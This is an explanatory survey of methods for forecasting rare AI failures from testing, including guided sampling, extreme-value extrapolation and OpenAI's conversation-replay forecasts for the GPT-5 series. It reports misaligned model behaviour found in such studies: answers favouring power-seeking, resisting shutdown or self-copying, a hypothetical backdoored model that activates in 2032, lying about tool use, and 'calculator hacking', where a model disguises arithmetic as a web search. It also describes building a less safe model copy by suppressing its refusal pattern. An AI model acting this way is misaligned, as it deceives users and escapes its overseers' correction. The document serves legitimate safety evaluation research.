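Testers can combine adversarial testing with rate estimation if they record how much they favoured each input. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration from DeepMind, using two simulated tasks. In one, an AI agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing posture, and failed if the body fell over. The researchers knew exactly how often each track or posture would occur because their own software generated them.

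The researchers first trained a model to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given start. The finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely for the model to learn from, so they used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. They then drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the outcome is partly random. A start with a 1% predicted chance of failure had a one in ten chance of being kept, and a start with a 0.01% predicted chance had a one in a hundred chance. They ran the agent on the starts they had kept, weighted each failure to correct for the selection, and averaged the results.

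The table compares this guided method with plain random testing. The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two show the effort needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Simulated episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
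| To estimate the rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

Using a predictor to guide testing reduced the amount of testing needed to find a failure by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but reduced the amount needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only about 14 and 34. Estimating the rate requires sampling all the weak spots rather than finding just one. If the predictor overlooks some kind of failure, the test will seldom include it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

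Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random tests' estimate if they find at least several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. The guided approach also depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If it has developed new weaknesses, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong cases.

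The researchers also tried a simpler attack, rerunning the starting conditions that had made the agent fail during training. One humanoid agent passed all of them but still fell when started in other postures. A developer that retests a new chatbot only on old jailbreaks (prompts that got past a model's safeguards) could similarly miss other prompts that work.

Guided testing also made it easier to choose between agents. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen through guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen through random testing.

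### Reweighting a language model's answers

Reweighting is harder to apply to a chatbot's inputs, because no simulator generates customers' messages with known frequencies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead reweights the model's outputs. It keeps the request fixed and estimates the probability that the request elicits the unwanted behavior, which may be too small to measure from a few responses.

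The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from this version and have a judge mark the harmful ones. Because a language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, they can calculate how likely the original model was to write each answer. If the original was a hundred times less likely than the unsafe version to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure.

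The team tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. For most requests, 1,000 answers from the unsafe version gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original model. Across the team's tests of misuse and misalignment, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking repeatedly, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

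Many requests had a small but nonzero probability of producing a harmful answer. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, the judge marked 1.6% of the answers as harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, the judge marked at least one as harmful for 74% of the requests. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of about 63% even for a model that never failed. The same error rate would add only 0.01 percentage points to the estimated probability for each request.

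An elicitation probability is only one part of the failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for the tester's wording may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the model fails when thousands of customers ask for the same thing in their own words. The team uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare events, to extend its estimates to untested requests. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how well the tested requests represent the ones customers will send.

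## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and sees no failures. The 3/*N* bound still allows a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300,000 failures a week for a chatbot with 100 million weekly conversations. The developer can learn more from the same test by measuring how close each conversation came to failing. If the riskiest of 100 inputs has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance, then the riskiest of 100,000 probably has an even higher chance.

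Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose article of the same title compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer don't reveal the drop.

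### From pass or fail to a score

The method starts from each input's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer to that input is a failure. Testers can estimate *p* by sampling many answers to the same input and counting the failures. If the failure is a particular piece of text, they can calculate *p* directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in it.

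The forecast concerns the inputs with the highest values of *p*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the threshold that only one input in *n* reaches:

P[*p* ≥ *Q*(*n*)] = 1/*n*

A test of 1,000 inputs gives a good estimate of *Q*(100) and a rough one of *Q*(1,000), but the developer needs to know *Q*(100,000) or *Q*(1,000,000).

Extending the trend in *p* itself soon gives impossible answers. If *p* grew tenfold with each tenfold increase in *n*, then 0.001 and 0.01 would be followed by 0.1, 1 and 10, and a probability can't exceed 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability to a score,

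ψ = −log(−log *p*)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* but has no upper limit. It is about −1.9 when *p* is 0.001, 0.4 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.99.

### Extending the line

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the highest of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, to follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of *S* is almost a straight line at high scores:

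log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest score has a rank frequency of about 1 in 1,000, the second highest about 2 in 1,000, and so on. They plot the logarithms of these frequencies against the scores and fit a straight line, which slopes downwards, so *a* is negative.

To make a forecast, they extend the line to the frequency they care about. If *Q*ψ(*n*) is the score that one input in *n* exceeds, then *S* equals 1/*n* at that score, and

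log(1/*n*) = *a* *Q*ψ(*n*) + *b*

Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, it follows that

*Q*ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before *b*, but that sign doesn't follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method independently and give the version shown here. The final step converts the score back to a probability, *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*ψ(*n*))).

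If these scores fall on a straight line, −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in *n*. Suppose the top 1% of test inputs have a *p* of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have a *p* of at least 0.01. Then −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and the forecast is based on the assumption that it will fall by a third with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

| How rare the input is | −log *p* | *p* |
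|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 inputs, and the others come from the line. The sign of *b* greatly affects the forecast. In this example, *a* is about −5.7 and *b* is about −15.6, so the printed formula would give a *p* of 0.99 for the one-in-100,000 input instead of 0.13.

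### Three ways to state the risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* inputs that the deployed system receives:

max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

They forecast it as *Q*(*n*), so in the example the worst-query risk for 100,000 inputs is 0.13.

Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs that produce the behaviour routinely, meaning with a probability above some threshold τ:

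P[*p* > τ]

The forecast frequency is 1/*n*, where *n* is the value at which *Q*(*n*) equals τ. If τ is one half, the line in the example gives a frequency of about one input in 47 million. A chatbot with 100 million weekly conversations would receive about two such inputs a week. However, this forecast extends the line to inputs 47,000 times rarer than any the test could measure.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the *n* inputs once:

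1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The aggregate risk of a deployment can be high even if no single input is likely to produce a failure. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To forecast this risk, the researchers simulate a deployment by randomly drawing an elicitation probability for each input, which is its chance of producing a failure. They take common values from the test and rare ones from the line fitted to the test results.

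These quantities all differ from the failure rate in use, which is the average of *p* over all real inputs. Aggregate risk is useful for failures where a single occurrence would be catastrophic. For milder failures, it is close to 100% in any large deployment, so it is more useful for the developer to estimate the number of failures.

All three also concern many different inputs. Forecasting the success of an attacker who keeps repeating one request is a separate problem, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* addresses it with a curve-fitting method. From 100 tries at each request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

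### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. The researchers removed any prompt that already contained a key word from the answer, then measured how likely four models were to reply with one fixed sentence containing the information. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model of each, before its training as an assistant.

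The team randomly divided the prompts into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so it could compare every forecast with the true answer. Its baseline, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's typical multiplicative error, where 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

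| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 inputs | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 inputs | 19 | 330 |

The behaviour-frequency forecasts used a different measure, the probability of a key word once the model had written the start of the sentence. These probabilities are higher, so more of them cross the thresholds.

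When the team used 900 prompts to predict the worst-query risk for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Anthropic publicised this figure, but the share across all combinations of sizes was 72%. For the typical error to be a factor of 47, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, though, since the chance of producing one exact sentence is usually very small. The average absolute difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02.

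Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe system. The line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a red team would want to know. The researchers sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the answers contained the key word. They left out substances for which the model already failed easily. The method's forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which a deployment prompt worked more than half the time but no test prompt did. These deployments contained at most 10,000 prompts.

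The team also tried the method on ordinary instructions rather than attacks. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to set up a chatbot for sales, medicine or some other job. They then gave 107 multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with one misaligned answer: seeking power, resisting shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. They tried to predict the highest probability of the misaligned answer under any system prompt in a larger set. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

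The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is the case where a forecast would be most useful. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well when the answers to ten questions were combined into one measure. The researchers also warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it is free to act.

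The forecasts can also help with choosing between two options, which is easier than predicting a rate. The researchers used them to decide whether an automated red team should spend its budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When one option was more than a hundred times better than the other, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

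### Errors in the line itself

Fitting a line to only ten points produces errors, some of them systematic. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method tends to overestimate risk even when the true tail is straight. The highest test scores are on average rarer than their ranks suggest, so the fitted line falls too gently and reaches very low frequencies only at scores that are too high. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. When it is 1,000 times the size of the test, that factor is almost ten. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, who underestimated the risk in only about a third of cases and whose overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

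A tail that isn't straight adds a further error, making the forecast too high if score growth slows among the rarest inputs and too low if it speeds up.

A standard check of the fit won't reliably reveal these problems. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of a small model's answers to 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise in the model's input. The noise seemed to make extreme toxicity scores much more common relative to moderately high ones, and the fitted curves passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30 and was negligible. Zhou estimated the tail's shape rather than the slope of a line, but used the top 100 scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues.

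The most serious underestimates come from rare kinds of input. Suppose one input in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles very badly, such as a particular style of jailbreak. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case a forecast extrapolated from that test will reflect only the other kinds. A deployment of 100,000 inputs will contain about ten of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates with real prompts as well. They took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and the dataset's publishers had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all of them. In one split of the prompts into test and deployment sets, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about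 60 times too low. Both sets came from the same collection, so a change in what users asked can't explain the result.

They change the model rather than the forecasting method, fine-tuning it so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, one in which a language model had to protect a password and one in which a simulated agent had to avoid traps. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training requires a large set of inputs like those the system will face.

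### When real inputs differ from the test

The method's central assumption is that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool of generated prompts. Their results therefore show how well the method handles up to about a thousand times more inputs, but they didn't test it on a different kind of input.

Attackers can break the assumption because they learn which inputs work. In the table above, the one-in-a-million input makes the model fail 26% of the time. At that rate, a deployment of 100,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of receiving it at all. If somebody posts it online and it becomes one input in 1,000, the same deployment will receive it about 100 times and fail about 26 times. The forecast is then far too low, even though the model is no weaker than before. The attackers in Jones and colleagues'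 experiments never adjusted their prompts in response to the model's answers.

Forecasts extrapolated from test results can also fail when ordinary customers find new uses for the system. A developer who tested a chatbot on office work has no scores from conversations in which teenagers ask about medication. If those conversations go wrong more often, the forecast will not account for it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of earlier conversations would contain that trigger.

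Schwarzer and Niekum tested one such mismatch in the password task. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also proved that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a handful of inputs barely affects those measures. A developer therefore can't confirm that a test set is suitable just by checking that it resembles real use overall.

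Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real inputs arrive. This keeps the test closer to current use, but it can't account for future shifts in real traffic.

### Making the estimates cheaper

The method requires an elicitation probability for every test input, and estimating one by sampling takes many answers. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 answers, so measuring 1,000 such inputs would take at least ten million answers. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other wording of the same information.

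The unsafe copy of a model that Angell and colleagues built in 2026 reduces the number of answers needed. With 500 answers per input instead of 10,000, the 1,000 inputs would take 500,000 answers instead of 10 million. To make the copy, the researchers compared the model's average internal activity on harmful requests with its average activity on harmless ones. The difference is a pattern associated with refusing, which they partly suppressed.

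The accuracy of the estimate depends on how unsafe the researchers make the copy of the model. A very unsafe copy produces many harmful answers, but the original model may almost never give those answers, and the copy may rarely produce the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give. The researchers therefore keep the copy close to the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities for each word, or let the copy write the opening of an answer and the original finish it. They try many combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the one that should give the most stable estimates.

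They then tested whether estimates for some inputs could predict the risk from others. If *F*(τ) is the share of inputs with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs exceeds τ is

1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

If 1% of inputs exceed the threshold, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new inputs will. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, which gave 7,725 inputs. They estimated *F* from a random 30% of these and compared the predictions with the results for the other 70%. The predictions were close at a range of thresholds.

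This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The held-out set was only a little over twice as large as the test set, and because the split was random, almost every request must have had rewordings in both. The calculation also takes *F* directly from the test inputs, so it gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest probability in the test. Forecasting for a much larger deployment would still require extending a line or curve beyond the data. Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' method with their own estimates.

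Building the unsafe copy requires access to the model's weights and some examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if the failure is very rare. Long answers are also a problem, because the correction for using the copy multiplies together one ratio for each word. If the copy makes each word of one answer 5% more likely and each word of another 4% more likely, then after 200 words the first answer is about 17,000 times more likely than under the original model and the second about 2,600 times. The second therefore counts almost seven times as much in the estimate, and a few such answers can dominate the estimate.

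In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the copy without examples, by rewarding it for getting closer to the event. During training they monitor how unequal the weights are and hold the copy back when a few answers start to dominate. For simple events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, such as the appearance of particular words, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The researchers used two small models and events whose true probabilities they could verify, so the result may not carry over to harmful behaviour that only a judge can recognise.

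Another approach, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples only from the original model and needs no unsafe copy. It pauses partway through the answers and continues more copies of those that seem to be heading for a failure. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each representing 1% of the total probability, and its internal activity suggests that 98 are harmless and two are suspicious. The method continues with 50 answers from each group, copying the suspicious ones and dropping some of the harmless ones. The 50 suspicious answers now share 2% of the probability, or 0.04% each. If five of them end in a failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%. Plain sampling would have finished only the two original suspicious answers and would probably have found no failure. Liu and colleagues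 prove that the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, so a poor guess about which ones are suspicious makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

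## Replaying real conversations to predict failure rates before release

A developer that already runs a popular chatbot can draw realistic test inputs from people's conversations with its current model. OpenAI's deployment simulation replays such conversations with the next model and uses the share of new replies that fail as its forecast of the failure rate after release.

Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with what the models did after release. They also made forecasts from adversarially chosen prompts, so their study is the most direct published comparison between such tests and failure rates in use. Three members of the team had described an earlier version of the method in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, claims only that the earlier version could predict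 whether a failure was about to become far more common.

### The five steps

The team first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The part that remains is called a prefix.

In the second step, the new model answers each prefix under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product. Because the prefixes come from real conversations, there are few signs that the model is being tested. Any earlier replies in a prefix still come from the old model.

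Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the team adds any new kinds to its list. Fourth, the team finalises the instructions for an AI judge, with one set for each kind of failure, and uses the judge's counts as the forecasts. Finally, after release, the same judge uses the same instructions to grade real conversations with the new model. Finalising the instructions in advance stops the team from redefining a failure to suit the forecast.

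In the paper's notation, *r*(*X* → *Y*) is the rate of a given failure when model *X* answers prefixes from model *Y*, and *r*(*X*) is the rate when people use *X*. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was *r*(5.4 → 5.2), since GPT-5.2 was the previous model in the series.

### Which conversations and which failures

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and the team removed identifying information first.

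The team left out temporary chats and data from OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API that other companies use to build on the models, and the coding agent Codex. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with file attachments. The forecasts and the later measurements both cover only the remaining conversations, so good agreement between them provides little evidence about the excluded uses.

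The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the final reply of each conversation for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or unsafe content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

GPT-5 was the first release in the series, which left three to forecast. The team forecast GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer to real predictions. The team registered one set in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a new set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

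### Turning adversarial scores into rates

The adversarial baseline was Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used in its release decisions. It consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI chose them for being difficult, which may offset any advantage they have over invented attacks in predicting real failures. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on this test with its measured failure rates in use.

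| Kind of failure | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The model failed on the violence prompts about 1,200 times as often as it produced disallowed violence in use. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so no single factor converts test failure rates into rates in use. The categories also ranked differently, with sexual content the most common of these failures in use but well behind harassment and violence in the test.

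Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each kind of failure,

log(rate in use) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

using the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the equation. Because zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to every count, a standard adjustment called Jeffreys smoothing that turns *K* failures in *N* trials into a rate of (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

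Three points are very few for fitting a line. On the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the three older models had failed 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the time, and their rates in use were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 didn't fail on any of the prompts, so the line had to be extended far below the earlier results, and it forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, close to the replay's prediction of 12.0. For harassment, the forecast from the prompts was closer than the replay's. The prompts gave 47.6 and the replay gave 36.5, while the observed rate was 63.4.

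A bad score on a test like this can also be a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable answers to the hate prompts fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

### Predicting the direction of change

Nine kinds of failure had a Challenging Prompts score, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the failure rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts scores correctly predicted seven (54%).

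Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. None of the four models failed any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no direction of change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without those three comparisons, the replay was right in nine out of ten and the prompts in seven out of ten. The prompts also predicted the wrong direction for helping with violent crime. GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of those prompts, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5, but the failure rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

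The replay had no such advantage on the 14 smaller changes, where it was right eight times and the prompts were right nine times. A developer deciding on a release cares more about large changes, and the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of those across all 20 kinds of failure. Still, the 13 comparisons on large changes are a small sample, and they cover only seven kinds of failure, four of them more than once. The replay was right and the prompts wrong in five of the 13, and the reverse never happened. This is good evidence that the replay is better, but not enough to say by how much.

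### How close the rates were

OpenAI reports that the replay's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 failures per 100,000 replies when 10 occur. Across the 60 combinations of failure type and release, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. Some failures are always much more common than others, so any forecast that assigns higher rates to the common ones will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that the rates would not change from GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

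| GPT-5.4 failures per 100,000 replies | Replay forecast | "No change" forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The team had preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, publicly recording them and the statistical tests it would use. The hypotheses were that the replay would beat the no-change forecast, that it would beat Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur more than about three times per 100,000 replies.

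The replay failed to beat the no-change forecast (*p* = 0.66). It was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but worse on average. The average used a score based on how improbable each forecast made the observed counts,

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* the number of failures among *N* replies. A lower score is better. This score gives common failures much more weight than rare ones. Predicting 127 fabricated facts instead of 322, an error of 2.5, cost the replay more against the no-change forecast than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking did.

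A few common failures therefore decided the outcome. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the replay ahead overall, and OpenAI has since said that its judge is less precise on that category. But the replay would have lost by much more if the comparison had left out lying about tools, the category where it did best.

Williams and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many respects. The simulation also has a bias, which hurts its predictions most when the actual failure rate barely changes. The replay was closer on eight of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

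This split favours the replay because it sorts the failures by what happened after release. A no-change forecast is bound to be off by at least 1.5 in the first group. Before a release, the developer doesn't know which group a failure will fall into, so it can't trust the replay only where it works best.

The replay outperformed Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.047), with better scores on six of nine kinds of failure. The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because after seeing the outcomes they found a mistake in how they had calculated the prompts' forecasts. Correcting it improved the prompts' results and raised *p* from 0.006 to 0.047. For the original March forecasts, *p* was 0.13, so the result also depended on improvements to the simulation.

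The audit found no new misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations, as the third hypothesis predicted. The threshold of three per 100,000 comes from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is about 0.5%. The researchers assume that their audit catches any behaviour that appears ten times or more, but they have little evidence for that beyond one case.

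### The calculator that posed as a search

That case is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had looked something up. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic across the series. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release after the fact, the audit found it. The original conversations with GPT-5 contained no examples to copy, so replaying old conversations can reveal a fault that only the new model has. However, calculator hacking was easy to find because, when it first appeared, it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

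It also produced the worst forecast. The replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of three.

To find out what went wrong, the team ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own conversations. The full error is the product of two parts:

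*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first bracket compares GPT-5.4 on old and new prefixes under the same simulated conditions, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces the product. The two differences partly cancel when they have opposite signs.

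Changes in traffic alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation itself must have understated calculator hacking at least eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different results a month later.

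OpenAI treats this as good news, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will do. That seems fair, but the five largest prediction errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates.

Later results suggest that the simulation has improved. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first had GPT-5.5 answer its own real prefixes again and compared the new replies with the originals. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also began to compare simulated GPT-5.6 with simulated GPT-5.5, instead of with real use, so that a bias common to both simulations would cancel. From this comparison, it forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and no calculator hacking.

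These checks test only how faithful the simulation is. OpenAI had changed its methods so much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it considered a fair check of those forecasts infeasible. A record of predictions and outcomes gives people reason to trust a forecasting method, but they have to start a new record after each redesign.

### Traffic that shifts while the model stays the same

Failure rates also change while the same model is deployed. Williams and colleagues measured weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and found that the median variation during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. A new model made the bigger difference only among the failures that varied most.

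OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The rest presumably reflects changes in what people were asking. A forecast can therefore be accurate for one fortnight and wrong for the next. The team checked GPT-5.4 only from the seventh to the twenty-first day after release, so its figures don't show how accurate the forecasts were in the second month.

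The researchers drew prefixes from the previous model's entire deployment, hoping that a long period would even out seasonal changes. They now think the most recent weeks would have been a better choice.

### Conversations anyone can use

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so the team tested whether outsiders could use the method by repeating it with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without their names. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply.

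The paper reports results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak signal, but the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and came from people who had agreed to have them published.

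Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, cover the same experiment with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, so their figures differ from the paper's. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, with a correlation of 0.65. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in its real deployment, so even old public chats can reveal a fault specific to a new model.

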